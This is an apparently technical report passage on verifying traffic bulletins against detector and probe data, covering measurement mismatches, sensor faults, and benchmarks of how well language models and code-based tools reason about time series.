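A checker may flag a correct claim because the claim and the reading refer to different quantities. A common example is checking a claim about average speed along a segment against a detector that measures speed at one point. Suppose traffic on the 2 km between junctions 4 and 5 moves at 90 km/h for the first 1.5 km and at 20 km/h in a queue over the last 500 metres. The trip takes 2.5 minutes, so the average speed is 48 km/h. A detector near junction 4 would correctly record 90 km/h, and one near junction 5 would correctly record 20 km/h. If the checker had only the detector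 near junction 4, a correct claim of 48 km/h would have a z of −4.7.

The problem is worse in towns. *Metropolitan Segment Traffic Speeds from Massive Floating Car Data in 10 Cities* (2023) notes that fixed detectors are sparse and may not represent a whole segment, particularly near traffic lights. Its own dataset uses vehicles' GPS positions, but vehicles on a nearby parallel road can distort the speeds.

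Another mismatch comes from comparing a detector's time mean with the space mean, the average over a stretch of road. Knoop, Hoogendoorn and van Zuylen (2009), in *Empirical Differences Between Time Mean Speed and Space Mean Speed*, give this relation between them:

$$v_{\text{time}} = v_{\text{space}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{v_{\text{space}}}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the speeds of the vehicles on the road. If the space mean is 90 km/h and the standard deviation is 10 km/h, the time mean is only about 1 km/h higher. In a jam with a space mean of 30 km/h and a standard deviation of 20 km/h, it is 13 km/h higher. The choice of average therefore matters most in slow traffic, where a checker that used the wrong one could dismiss a real jam as spurious.

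Knoop and colleagues measured the difference using nearly four weeks of data on individual vehicles from Amsterdam's ring road in 2005. The two averages differed by up to a factor of four, with the largest gaps at low speeds. Even with a factor of two, a detector would report a 30 km/h jam as 60 km/h. If a detector stores only the time mean, a program cannot calculate the space mean exactly without data on how much the speeds varied.

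The claim and the sensor reading must also cover the same averaging period. If traffic moves at 90 km/h for ten minutes and 30 km/h for the next five, the 15-minute average is 70 km/h. A correct claim of 30 km/h for the last five minutes would have a z of −4.5 against that average. Knoop and colleagues tried periods from ten seconds to fifteen minutes and found that the gap between the two types of average grew with longer periods.

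Data can also arrive late. *A methodology for calculating the latency of GPS-probe data* (2018) compares vehicle GPS speeds with Bluetooth measurements on two freeway corridors in South Carolina. In one example, the researchers shifted the GPS data by five minutes to correct for the delay. If a jam forms during such a delay, the checker may compare a correct claim about the jam with readings of the free-flowing traffic before it.

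### Commercial speed data against roadside measurements

The Eastern Transportation Coalition, a partnership of 19 US states and the District of Columbia, regularly tests the speed data that companies sell to its members. The Coalition's *Atlanta Travel Time Study* (2024) covers GA-400, a busy freeway, from 4 to 16 December 2023. Five companies supplied speeds for 18 segments. The researchers dropped five segments because of problems with equipment or data and analysed the other 13.

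To measure speeds independently, a contractor placed Bluetooth sensors at the ends of the segments. When two consecutive sensors detect the same device in a passing car, the time between detections gives the car's travel time and therefore its average speed over the segment. The researchers filtered out unusual trips, calculated the space-mean speed for each five minutes and excluded periods with too few trips or too much variation. Both sets of speeds cover the same segments and five-minute periods, which prevents several of the mismatches described above.

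They then calculated the average error size and the bias, in which positive and negative errors can cancel out. The contracts require an average error size below 5 mph (8 km/h) and a bias below 4 mph (6.4 km/h) in either direction. All five companies met both limits in every speed range. The table gives the differences from the mean Bluetooth speed in miles per hour.

| Company | Average error, 0–30 mph | Average error, 45–60 mph | Average error, over 60 mph | Bias, all speeds |
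|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carto | 2.1 | 4.5 | 2.7 | +1.3 |
| HERE | 2.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | +1.6 |
| INRIX | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | +0.3 |
| Iteris | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Timmons | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.7 | +1.3 |

The figures for Carto and Timmons are nearly identical because TomTom supplied the data for both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Separate speed ranges matter because traffic moved faster than 60 mph in about 72% of the five-minute periods, so a single average would mostly reflect free-flowing traffic.

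An operator could use such results to set the sensor spread in the z test. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times their average size. Carto's average error of 2.1 mph in slow traffic would then give a standard deviation of about 4.2 km/h, close to the 4 km/h in the ring-road example. Its average error of 4.5 mph in the 45–60 mph range would give about 9 km/h, so a single spread would not fit all speeds.

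The study also measured delay in 101 periods of congestion by shifting each company's speed curve in time until it best matched the Bluetooth curve. Only Carto and Iteris delivered their data in real time, so only their delays could be certified. As congestion set in, Carto's data lagged by an average of 1.1 minutes and Iteris's by 2.4 minutes. However, the researchers recorded each Bluetooth trip at the time it ended. When they used the start time instead, the average delay rose by 3 to 3.5 minutes for all the companies, although the companies' data had not changed.

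Earlier tests suggest that the bias has varied over the years. According to *I-95 Corridor Coalition* (2016), a summary by INRIX, one of the companies, reported speeds on freeways along the US East Coast were on average 1.5 mph too low in 2008–09, 0.7 mph too low over the next two years, and 0.2 mph too high by 2012–13. The summary covers more than 600,000 comparisons. An operator who corrects for bias should therefore measure it again from time to time.

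The Atlanta study grouped the periods by Bluetooth speed, so its results do not show how often the companies reported jams that did not exist. If a company wrongly showed 20 mph in 1% of the periods when traffic was moving at 65 mph, that would add only 0.45 mph to its average error at high speeds, and the company could still easily meet the 5 mph limit. To find the share of reported jams that were false, the researchers would have to take every period in which a company reported slow traffic and count how often the Bluetooth sensors recorded fast traffic.

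## How well language models read sensor data as evidence

An operator could skip the residual test, give a language model the bulletin and the detector readings, and ask it whether the bulletin is right. The model would have to find the readings relevant to each claim, read the numbers correctly and draw a valid conclusion. Researchers have tested these abilities mostly in fields other than traffic, and models often fail at one step even when their final answer is right.

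### Finding the right series and dates

Strong and Vlachos (2025), in *TSVer*, tested models on 304 real claims that 41 fact-checking organisations had examined. They also collected 400 time series (records of one quantity at successive times) from the website Our World in Data, on subjects such as emissions, population and tax. Each series covers many countries and has about 11,000 records on average. Annotators marked the series and years relevant to each claim and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence, which includes cherry-picking.

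The model first reads the titles and descriptions of all the series and lists the relevant ones. It then narrows them down to certain countries and years, because the full series are usually too long. The full series that Gemini 2.5 Pro picked totaled less than a million tokens for only 31% of the claims. A program loads the chosen slices as text tables, and the model then gives a verdict and an explanation.

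Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 178 of the 280 test claims correctly (63.57%), GPT-5.2 176, and Mistral Large 174. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored about 54%, since fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect are false. Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models.

The dates a model compares can change its verdict on a claim. In 2021, Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, made a claim about Britain's emissions and economic growth. Gemini compared 1990 with 2019 and found support for the claim. The annotators used 1990 to 2020, which includes the first year of the pandemic, and the original fact-check faulted Johnson for relying on figures that left that year out. Gemini's verdict was wrong, though it may have read every number correctly.

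Strong and Vlachos score the choice of dates by overlap:

$$J = \frac{\text{years in both ranges}}{\text{years in either range}}$$

For the Johnson claim, the overlap is 30/31, or 0.97, so an error that changed the verdict barely lowers the score. Strong and Vlachos multiply the overlap by an F1 score for choosing the right series. Gemini averaged 27.87 out of 100 on the combined measure, so most of its selections were much further off than the one for the Johnson claim. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, selected about 112 series per claim, compared with Gemini's 10, and exceeded its input limit on 42.5% of the claims. Strong and Vlachos did not test the models with the correct series and dates supplied, so their results do not show how many wrong verdicts came from poor selection and how many from poor reasoning.

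Whether a traffic claim is true also depends on the dates or times compared. Suppose northbound traffic on the ring road moved at 30 km/h at 16:15, 70 km/h at 16:30 and 38 km/h at 16:45. At 16:45, "Traffic has slowed" is true compared with 16:30 but false compared with 16:15. The amount of data is also a problem. If each of England's 19,364 detectors reported every fifteen minutes, they would produce about 1.9 million readings a day for each quantity measured, so a model could read only a small selection.

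### Do the answers depend on the readings?

A model can answer a question about data correctly without using the data, for example by guessing from the wording. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested for this in four systems built to answer questions about time series. They took 2,600 questions from existing tests and asked each one with the original series and with six altered versions, keeping the question and expected answer the same. The table shows the accuracy of one system, TimeOmni-VL, on two of the six tasks.

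| Series the system received | Is there an anomaly? | Which pattern is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.9% | 58.4% |
| Same values in random order | 56.5% | 50.4% |
| Every value replaced by the average | 46.3% | 18.6% |
| Random values with a similar average and spread | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| Series from a different question | 47.0% | 56.0% |
| No series | 45.6% | 58.9% |
| All zeros | 45.6% | 19.4% |

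TimeOmni-VL needed the data to find anomalies. Without a series, it labelled every sample normal, which was right for 45.6% of them. On questions about patterns, it was as accurate with no data as with the original series. Removing the series still changed 48% of its answers, so the model had been using it, but about as many answers became right as became wrong. An operator who looked only at total accuracy would not see that the series affected the answers.

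Altering the data can change the right answer, so a lower score on altered data is not always a failure. For example, a series whose values have all been made identical no longer has a trend, but the answer "no trend" would count as an error. Chen and colleagues therefore worked out new answers for some questions that compare two series. Where the right answer had changed, the system TimeOmni-1 gave the new answer 78.9% of the time and the old one 15.0% of the time. Another system, Time-MQA, gave the new answer 50.8% of the time.

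Replacing the past values with their average cut TimeOmni-1's forecasting error by 24%. Its forecasts moved towards a flat line at the historical average, which was often closer to what happened. The model had apparently been giving too much weight to fluctuations in the past values. A traffic operator could run a similar test by giving a model readings from the wrong road. If the model judges bulletins just as accurately as it did with the right readings, the readings are not helping.

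### Explanations that misreport the data

Chen and colleagues also checked TimeOmni-1's and TimeOmni-VL's explanations against the original data. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, split each explanation into claims about the series and compared each claim with the values. The data supported 49.4% of TimeOmni-1's claims and 50.1% of TimeOmni-VL's. The rest either contradicted the data or could not be verified from it.

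| Share of whole explanations that | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the data correctly, under a strict standard | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Reason validly from what they state | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| Agree with the system's own answer | 64.0% | 92.2% |

The figures in the first row are low partly because one false claim can make a whole explanation wrong. If half of all claims are sound and an explanation contains five independent ones, all five will be sound only about 3% of the time. Agreement between an explanation and an answer is weak evidence that the explanation is accurate. In the last row, TimeOmni-VL's explanations nearly always led to its answer, but few described the data correctly.

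In one case, TimeOmni-1 was asked which of two series had the larger range. It correctly calculated 14 for the first and 7.29 for the second, then answered that the second was larger. In another case, it found the highest value but placed it at position 72 instead of 100. With traffic data, the first error would mean reading two speeds correctly but comparing them wrongly, and the second would put a real jam at the wrong time.

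These are small specialised systems, built on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the figures do not describe the leading general models. GPT-5.6 Sol's performance as the checker offers some evidence about those. A person who labelled 240 of the claims without seeing its labels agreed with it on 95.8% of them. For 100 whole explanations, they agreed on 98% of the verdicts about the data and 89% of those about the reasoning. This suggests that a strong model can compare short statements with a supplied series quite reliably, though one person's labels are limited evidence.

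### Writing an explanation and judging one

A model that writes poor explanations might still recognise a good one. Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *TSQueryBench*, compared the two abilities using 500 artificial series and ten types of question. They wrote three explanations for each series and graded them 2, 1 or 0:

- **2, correct:** the pattern and the numbers are right.
- **1, partially correct:** the pattern is right, but the numbers are off by up to 15%.
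- **0, incorrect:** the explanation denies the pattern, for example, or puts it in the wrong place.

Six models wrote their own explanations, which a person graded on the same scale. The models also picked the best of the three prepared explanations and graded each of the three separately. The table shows the share of each model's own explanations that were fully correct, then its accuracy in judging the prepared ones.

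| Model | Writing | Picking the best of three | Grading one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge explanations more reliably than they write them. However, guessing would score about 33% on either judging task, while a model is very unlikely to write a correct explanation by luck. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B graded explanations no better than chance.

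The gap between writing an explanation and picking one was clearest on questions about a change in volatility, meaning how widely the values vary. The models wrote correct explanations at most 4% of the time but picked the best one 36% to 62% of the time. In one case, Qwen3 8B noticed that the variation had decreased, but it put the change at step 34 instead of 45 and left out the size. It then picked the right explanation when it saw all three candidates. The candidates supplied the step and the variation, so the model did not have to find or calculate them.

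With sudden spikes, the pattern reversed for some models. Gemma 4 31B wrote a correct explanation 98% of the time but picked the best of three explanations only 50% of the time. In the published example, the value jumps from 16.17 to 89.20, an increase of about 452%. The correct explanation gives 451.51% and the partially correct one gives 470.4%. A model that ruled out the incorrect explanation and guessed between the other two would be right half the time, which matches Gemma's score. A program would get this right every time by dividing the difference between the two values by 16.17.

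The judging scores may also be too high because the incorrect explanations were deliberately wordy and hedged, so a model could recognise some of them by their style without reading the series. Removing the series, as Chen and colleagues did, would show how much the style helped. Most of the models were also small or old. For a traffic checker, the middle grade, "partially correct", matters most, because a bulletin with the right road and roughly the right speed sounds convincing. The published scores do not show how often the models mistook a partially correct explanation for a correct one.

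### Letting code do the calculation

Many of these errors are in arithmetic or comparison, which ordinary code does without mistakes. An obvious design lets the language model choose what to look up and explain the result, while code selects the readings and compares them with the claim. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026) describes a traffic model that divides the work in this way. Its tools calculate the gap between simulated and observed counts at each sensor, and a language model proposes repairs based on the results. In some tests, the tools also identify the road link, so the language model chooses only how much to scale the link's capacity.

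*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) tested whether two open models answer multiple-choice questions about time series better when they can use code. The models were given the numbers in the prompt, a tool for running Python code on the data, or both. On one set of 746 questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 65.3% with the numbers alone, 70.4% with code alone and 78.0% with both. Qwen3-next-80b scored 63.5%, 56.4% and 68.1% respectively, so it did worse with code alone than with the numbers alone. Guessing would have scored 40.1%.

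Models made different kinds of mistakes when they used code instead of reading the numbers. According to a language model that reviewed the answers, the share with an unsuitable overall strategy fell from 33% to 10%, but the share with a suitable strategy and a wrong method, such as an arbitrary threshold, rose from 7% to 24%. One model measured the period of a square wave by counting sign changes and missed that the pattern changed halfway through the series. Seeing the numbers can expose such a mistake, which may be why models did best when they combined code with reading the numbers. Models that read the numbers directly also found outliers better than models that used only code (74.0% against 64.8%).

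Stronger models have had similar trouble. In *TimeSage-MT* (2026), a test of agents that analyse time series over several turns, models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72 to 79 for correct code but only 15 to 18 for numerical accuracy.

Restricting what the model can write seems to help more. In *Flash-Fusion* (Patherya, Dhekne and Romero, 2025), a model answers questions about sensor data by arranging 24 ready-made operations, such as filtering or averaging. It sees a summary of each column instead of the readings, and a program checks the plan before running it. Asked whether the northern half of a university bus route was rougher than the southern half, the model chose to split the readings at the middle latitude and compare how much the acceleration varied. Code calculated averages of 0.37 for the north and 0.16 for the south, so the answer was yes.

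Across this bus data, heart recordings and motion data, the system answered 92.2% of questions correctly. The same language model scored 76.1% when it wrote its own code and 27.8% when it read the values in its prompt. The 27.8% is partly due to missing data, since only 1,000 to 2,500 rows fitted in the prompt and some datasets had millions. Most of the system's advantage over the model writing its own code came from questions that needed several steps or a prediction. On simple lookups, the model's own code was right more than 95% of the time, and looking up the speed on one stretch of road at 16:45 is about as simple.

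### A planner that never sees the readings

*SenseAgent* (Zhao, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the roles further. It recognises activities such as walking or lying down from motion sensors in phones and wearables. A neural network classifies the readings, but it does worse when someone wears the sensor in a new place, such as the ankle instead of the wrist, partly because gravity then acts on the sensor from a different direction.

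Code summarises the new readings in a report that includes the classifier's confidence and the apparent consistency of the direction of gravity, among other things. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, receives only this report. It can keep the classifier's output, correct for the direction of gravity, or handle still and moving periods separately. A verifier with fixed thresholds rejects the gravity correction if the evidence for it is weak and the classifier is already confident.

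The results below are F1 scores averaged over all activities, where 1 is perfect, and they use no labelled examples from the new setting.

| What was new | Classifier alone | SenseAgent |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.773 | 0.770 |
| The sensor's position or device | 0.656 | 0.687 |
| Both | 0.612 | 0.658 |

SenseAgent helped when the sensor's position or the device changed, but not when only the user did. The verifier was essential on one of the four datasets, Feng, where the gravity correction would have made results worse in 98.1% of runs. The language model kept proposing the correction, and the verifier intervened 93.7% of the time. Without the verifier, the score fell from 0.772 to 0.576. But the verifier was sometimes too lenient on another dataset, TNDA, where the final result was worse than the classifier's alone in about a quarter of runs.

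The language model also contributed, raising the overall score by 0.027, while fixed rules that used the same reports, tools and verifier raised it by only 0.003. Always choosing the best option with hindsight would have raised it by 0.041. The verifier overruled proposals from a stronger model, GPT-5.4, much less often on one dataset, but using that model changed the final scores by less than 0.004 on the two datasets tested. Once the model could choose sensibly among the options, the code and the verifier largely determined the result.

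For the ring-road bulletin, a similar system could let the model choose whether to check a claim against detector readings, the closure log or a camera. Code would then calculate the residual and apply a fixed rule to turn it into a verdict. SenseAgent's results cannot show how accurate such a checker would be, because recognising activities is a different task from testing claims about traffic.

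### Correct arithmetic on the wrong data

Code doesn't help if the model uses it to retrieve the wrong readings, such as southbound speeds for a claim about northbound traffic. Patherya and colleagues check that each column exists and holds the right type of data, but they leave it to future work to check whether it is the column the user meant. Checking that something exists can catch a query about a junction the road doesn't have, but it would miss a query about the wrong carriageway because both carriageways exist.

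A query can just as easily select the wrong hour. Suppose the ring road is in Germany and its database stores times in UTC, which is two hours behind local time in May. A query for 16:45 would select readings from 18:45 local time. If the checker ran the query immediately, it would find no readings and return "cannot tell". If it ran the query the next day, it might find a speed of 92 km/h and flag a correct claim of 38 km/h.

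A model may also answer even when its query fails. In one of Rechtorík and colleagues' examples, the code kept producing syntax errors, so the model assumed that two series were positively correlated and answered accordingly. A traffic checker should base its verdict on a database result and return "cannot tell" if the query fails.

One way to expose a wrong selection is to write it down before running anything. In *VeriFin* (2026), a system that checks financial claims, a planner specifies the measure, period, unit, inputs and calculation for each claim. A traffic version would list the details that make a traffic claim complete, plus the time zone and the type of average. A program could compare this list with the fields of a structured forecast. For a prose bulletin, a person could compare the list with the text for a sample of past checks. This would show how often the checker had looked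 up the wrong road or hour, and the person wouldn't need to know what the traffic had been like.

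## Faulty sensors and evidence that is not independent

A query for the right road, direction and hour can still return a wrong speed if the detector is faulty. That reading can cause the check to reject a correct claim or accept a false one. If the forecaster used the same reading, the forecast and the check can agree even though both are wrong.

### How detectors fail

Bickel, Chen and colleagues (2007) describe in *Measuring Traffic* the problems they met while running PeMS, which collects California's motorway detector data. At the time, it received readings from about 22,000 loops every 30 seconds. Loops can stick on or off, count one vehicle several times, pick up interference from one another or fail only now and then. Some of these faults, and errors in the database, could mislead a checker on the ring road in the following ways.

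| Fault | Correct claim it can flag | False claim it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Loop stuck at a congested reading | Traffic is moving freely | There is a jam |
| Zeros that mean "no data" | The road is open | The road is closed |
| Loop counts vehicles in the next lane | The lane is closed | The lane is open |
| Occupancy reads too high | Traffic is moving freely | Traffic has slowed |
| Database gives the wrong direction | Northbound traffic is moving freely | There is a northbound jam |

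A dead loop records no vehicles and zero occupancy, but so does a working loop when nothing passes. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, about ten should pass every 30 seconds, so a run of zeros suggests a fault or a closure. At 60 vehicles an hour, about 61% of 30-second intervals would be empty even with a working loop, if vehicles arrived independently. A loop stuck at a plausible value is harder to spot. A single reading of 9% occupancy looks like free-flowing traffic, even if the loop has recorded exactly 9% since the morning.

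A research report for Caltrans, California's transport department, describes two kinds of miscount that are hard to diagnose at the roadside. In splashover, a loop registers a vehicle in the next lane, so a closed lane can appear to carry traffic. In pulse breakup, one vehicle produces two or more signals. If a tenth of the vehicles on the ring road were lorries and the loop counted each lorry twice, a flow of 1,200 vehicles an hour would be recorded as 1,320. A speed calculated from a single loop would also rise by about 10%, from 90 to 99 km/h.

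Bickel and colleagues call loops "almost impossible to calibrate accurately". If a loop's sensitivity drifts until its occupancy readings are 20% too high, the calculated speed drops from 90 to 75 km/h. About 18% of correct claims would then fail the ring-road z test, instead of 1%. A false claim of 60 km/h would pass, because it is only 15 km/h below the faulty reading.

A database can also record the wrong location for a working detector. If someone entered a southbound loop as northbound, every southbound jam would support a false claim of a northbound jam. Reviewing the query would not reveal the mistake, because the query would be correct. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists independent checks that a language model's summary of road conditions needs before a traffic centre uses it. These include the alignment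 of location and time, and the freshness of the source, which matters when a controller keeps resending an old reading.

Even a working loop can falsely indicate a jam at night. Bickel and colleagues compared speeds calculated from single-loop data with speeds from a double loop on Interstate 80. Around 1 am one day, the calculated speed rose to 120 mph and then fell to 30 mph, while traffic was moving at a nearly constant 64 mph. When only ten vehicles pass, a single lorry noticeably changes their average length and therefore the calculated speed.

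To steady the estimate, the team gave each new five-minute value a weight of N/(N + 50), where N is the number of vehicles, and gave the remaining weight to the previous estimate. With ten vehicles, the new value gets a weight of one-sixth. This suppresses false jams but also delays the detection of real ones. If a crash at night slowed traffic from 100 to 20 km/h and ten vehicles still passed every five minutes, the smoothed speed ten minutes later would be about 76 km/h.

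### Testing a detector on a whole day of readings

A single 30-second reading is hard to judge unless it is absurd. Early fault tests set limits on flow and occupancy and rejected any reading outside them. In 2003, Chao Chen and colleagues proposed a different method, the daily-statistics algorithm, which PeMS was using when Bickel and colleagues described it. It judges each loop on a full day of readings (2,880 if none are missing):

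1. Count the readings with an occupancy of zero. Too many suggest a dead loop.
2. Count the readings with an occupancy above zero but no vehicles. A stationary vehicle can cause a few of these, but a large number suggests a fault.
3. Count the readings with an occupancy above 35%. Too many suggest a loop that is stuck on.
4. Calculate the entropy of the occupancy readings, which measures how varied they are.
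5. Compare the four scores with thresholds chosen from experience. If any score fails, treat the loop as bad for the whole day.
6. Treat the loop as bad on the next day too, because the result arrives only when the day is over.

The entropy is:

$$S_4 = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Here p(x) is the share of readings with occupancy x. If the occupancy never changes, one value has a share of 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the entropy is zero. The published rule flags any score above its threshold, but for entropy it must flag scores below the threshold, because a stuck loop has the lowest possible score.

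A ring-road loop stuck at an occupancy of 39% all day would fail both the third score and the entropy test. A loop stuck at 9% would fail only the entropy test. If either loop became stuck at 16:00, a checker would keep treating its readings as valid until midnight because it had passed the previous day's test. By then, 960 of the day's readings would be identical, which might not be enough to fail the test. Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that the method never flags a moderate number of bad readings from an otherwise good loop.

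The test may also reject good evidence. When an operator closes a road for a whole day, a working loop records only zeros, just as a dead one would. A checker that relied on the test could then discard the readings that supported a correct report of the closure.

Comparing neighbouring loops can expose faults that are hard to see in a single loop's readings. At one station on Interstate 210, loops in two of the four lanes malfunctioned intermittently, which became obvious when the team plotted their readings against those from the other lanes. Such a comparison has to allow for normal differences, since inner lanes often carry more traffic than outer ones and nearby ramps change the pattern.

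### How many detectors are out of order

In the San Francisco Bay Area, 47.3% of loop detectors were out of order at the end of June 2025, according to Caltrans' *District 04 Mobility Performance Report* (2025). The *District 07 Mobility Performance Report* (2025) gives 76.8% for Los Angeles and Ventura counties, and the *District 05 Mobility Performance Report* (2025) gives 3.9% for the central coast. For the whole state, the California Transportation Commission (2026) rated 20.0% of transportation management systems in poor condition in 2025, but that category covers more than detectors.

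The district figures appear to come from PeMS's automatic diagnosis. If so, they count some working loops as faulty and leave out faulty loops that passed the tests.

### What missing sensors do to a forecast

Traffic forecasts depend on the same detectors that are used to check them. Hamad and colleagues measured how quickly forecasts deteriorate as sensors drop out. They used two standard two-month datasets from PeMS, PEMS04, which has 307 sensors in the Bay Area, and PEMS08, which has 170 in the San Bernardino area. They trained four forecasting models on complete data, then replaced the input readings from randomly chosen sensors with zeros and ran the models without retraining. They tested three random selections for each share of missing sensors.

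The study defined a model as unusable once its average error exceeded a limit based on 10% of the mean flow, speed and occupancy.

| Model | Sensors missing at the limit, PEMS04 | Sensors missing at the limit, PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba4Traffic | about 11% | about 16% |
| DCRNN | about 6% | about 9% |
| D2STGNN | about 4% | about 11% |
| Trafformer | about 4% | about 12% |

D2STGNN was the most accurate model on both datasets when every sensor worked. With 10% of the sensors missing, its error on PEMS04 was more than four times as large, and it became the least accurate of the four models. Its hour-ahead forecasts worsened most, with about two and a half times the error of its five-minute forecasts. Trafformer reached the limit just as early on PEMS04, even though its error grew more slowly, because it started closest to the limit.

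US rules require real-time traffic systems to have at least 90% of their information available, which the researchers take to mean that at most 10% of sensors should be out of order. In the Bay Area, nearly 50% of loops were out of order. The comparison is loose because Caltrans counts individual loops, and a working loop in the next lane may still provide some information about the same stretch of road.

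The limits in the table are based on an average of the flow, speed and occupancy errors, each measured in standard deviations. Speed varies so little on these roads that 10% of the mean speed on PEMS04 is 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for flow and 0.11 for occupancy. Good speed forecasts can therefore offset poor occupancy forecasts in the average. The published figures imply that Mamba4Traffic's average occupancy error on PEMS04 was already about 17% of the mean with every sensor working. For speed alone, the models might stay usable with more sensors missing than the table suggests.

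Using zeros probably also made the results worse, because a model trained on complete data cannot distinguish a zero that means "no data" from a standstill. Hamad and colleagues leave other substitutes, such as the last good reading, to later work. They also leave out failures that affect neighbouring sensors together, which could do more harm because the model would lose the readings closest to the gap. The errors are averages over all sensors, including those with zeroed inputs, so the study does not show how much forecasts worsened where the detectors still worked.

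### When the forecast and the check share a fault

A detector outage removes the evidence needed to check forecasts where they are likely to be worst. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 road segments, 100 have no working detector. If 2% of forecasts are false where detectors work and 20% are false where they don't, the system makes 18 false forecasts for segments with working detectors and 20 for the rest. A checker that relies on those detectors can catch at most 18 of the 38, or 47%. Its reported results would look much better, because they would leave out the segments marked "cannot tell", which have most of the errors.

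A stuck detector is worse because it makes a check appear to succeed. Suppose the ring road has one northbound detector between junctions 4 and 5, and its controller keeps resending the same reading of 20 km/h while traffic moves at 90. At 16:30, the forecaster sees an hour of slow traffic and predicts 20 km/h for 17:00. At 17:00, the checker looks up the measured speed and finds 20 km/h. Both values are 70 km/h too low, so the errors cancel:

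$$\text{claim} - \text{reading} = (-70) - (-70) = 0$$

The z test assumes that the two errors are independent, but here they are the same error, so the agreement shows only that the forecaster copied its input accurately. Chain-of-verification with database answers would fail in the same way, no matter how carefully the model wrote its questions.

Other evidence could break the tie:

- **A neighbouring detector** 1 km away might show 90 km/h. That would cast doubt on the jam but not disprove it, because a queue can end between two detectors. If the upstream detector still showed 90 km/h after an hour of supposed congestion, a growing queue would be hard to believe.
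- **A camera** would show whether vehicles were crawling or moving freely, though only on the part of the road in view.
- **Vehicle positions** would give a travel time. At 90 km/h, a car covers the 2 km between the junctions in 80 seconds, whereas at 20 km/h it takes six minutes. A few complete trips would be enough to tell them apart.

Other sources used to check a forecast may not be independent of the faulty detector or of the forecast itself. A neighbouring loop may use the same roadside controller as the detector, a camera may use the same communication link, and the forecast may already use vehicle positions as input. An operator who keeps a list of the sources behind each forecast can at least avoid checking the forecast against its own inputs.

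Estimated readings can create the same problem less visibly. When a loop fails, PeMS fills the gap using other loops at the same location. Bickel and colleagues explain that it uses past data to model how each pair of loops is related, makes one estimate from each neighbour that seems to be working, and combines the estimates. If the loop in lane 2 has failed and the only other loop is a stuck one that has not yet failed the daily test, the value for lane 2 will be calculated from the stuck reading and will seem to confirm it. A checker should therefore accept only measured values, not estimated ones, as reference values.

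### Ninety-nine phones and one car

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert posted a video of a handcart carrying 99 phones through Berlin. As the cart moved along almost empty streets, Google Maps turned them from green to red. Weckert said in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that each phone had its own SIM card and Google account and was running navigation. The idea came from a May Day demonstration, where the map showed a huge jam on a street full of people with no cars nearby. Other people have since repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

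A system that counts accounts or SIM cards would treat the 99 phones as separate sources, but they amounted to a single observation because one cart set the speed of all of them. A loop detector in the road would have added much more information, because a real jam of 99 cars produces high occupancy and a handcart does not.

According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), the false jam appeared only while the cart was moving along an empty street. When a vehicle drove past at normal speed, the map showed normal traffic again. This detail comes from Weckert, not from Google, which responded to the stunt with a joke and did not explain how it weighs evidence for the map. The map can't have relied on a simple average of speeds, because 99 phones moving at 4 km/h and one car at 50 km/h would average about 4.5 km/h.

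It makes sense to give the car more weight, because a slow phone may belong to a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone looking for parking, but a car cannot drive at 50 km/h through a stationary queue. The exceptions are vehicles that can bypass the queue, such as motorcycles or buses with their own lane. A second source is therefore useful when it rules out an explanation that the first cannot, and one such source may be stronger evidence than many more sources like the first.

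### Forecasts that change the traffic

Reliable sensor data can still mislead a checker if drivers react to the forecast. Suppose the two northbound lanes of the ring road carry 2,400 vehicles an hour, and a crash closes one lane, leaving room for 1,800 an hour. The queue then grows by 600 vehicles an hour. After half an hour it holds 300 vehicles, and a driver who joins it waits ten minutes. If a warning persuades a quarter of the drivers to leave at junction 4 from the start, only 1,800 an hour remain and no queue forms. A checker that looked only at the speed afterwards would count the forecast as a false alarm, even though the warning prevented the jam.

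Planning models involve a similar circularity. Bickel and colleagues explain that these models typically assume drivers take the quickest route. But the travel time on each route depends on how many drivers choose it, so the model repeats the calculation until traffic and travel times are consistent.

The same reasoning applies to a published delay. If P is the predicted delay in minutes and each minute diverts 4% of drivers (an invented figure), the delay that results after half an hour is:

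$$D = 10 - 1.6P$$

The delay cannot fall below zero. If the forecast is ten minutes, 40% of drivers divert and there is no delay, but if the forecast is no delay, nobody diverts and the delay is ten minutes. Only a forecast of about 3.8 minutes comes true. An operator who set each forecast to the last observed delay would alternate between forecasting ten minutes and no delay, and each forecast would be wrong.

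A detector on the exit ramp at junction 4 could help to distinguish a jam that the warning prevented from one that was wrongly forecast. If 300 more vehicles than usual left there in the half-hour after the warning, adding them back to the traffic would produce the forecast queue. If the number leaving was normal and no queue formed, the forecast was wrong.

A false warning can also change the traffic. Android Authority points out that Weckert's jam could have sent nearby drivers onto other routes even though the street was clear. A false closure, like the one near Wiesbaden, may even reduce the evidence against it, because drivers who follow the map avoid the road and their phones no longer show traffic moving there.

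### Deciding between conflicting sources

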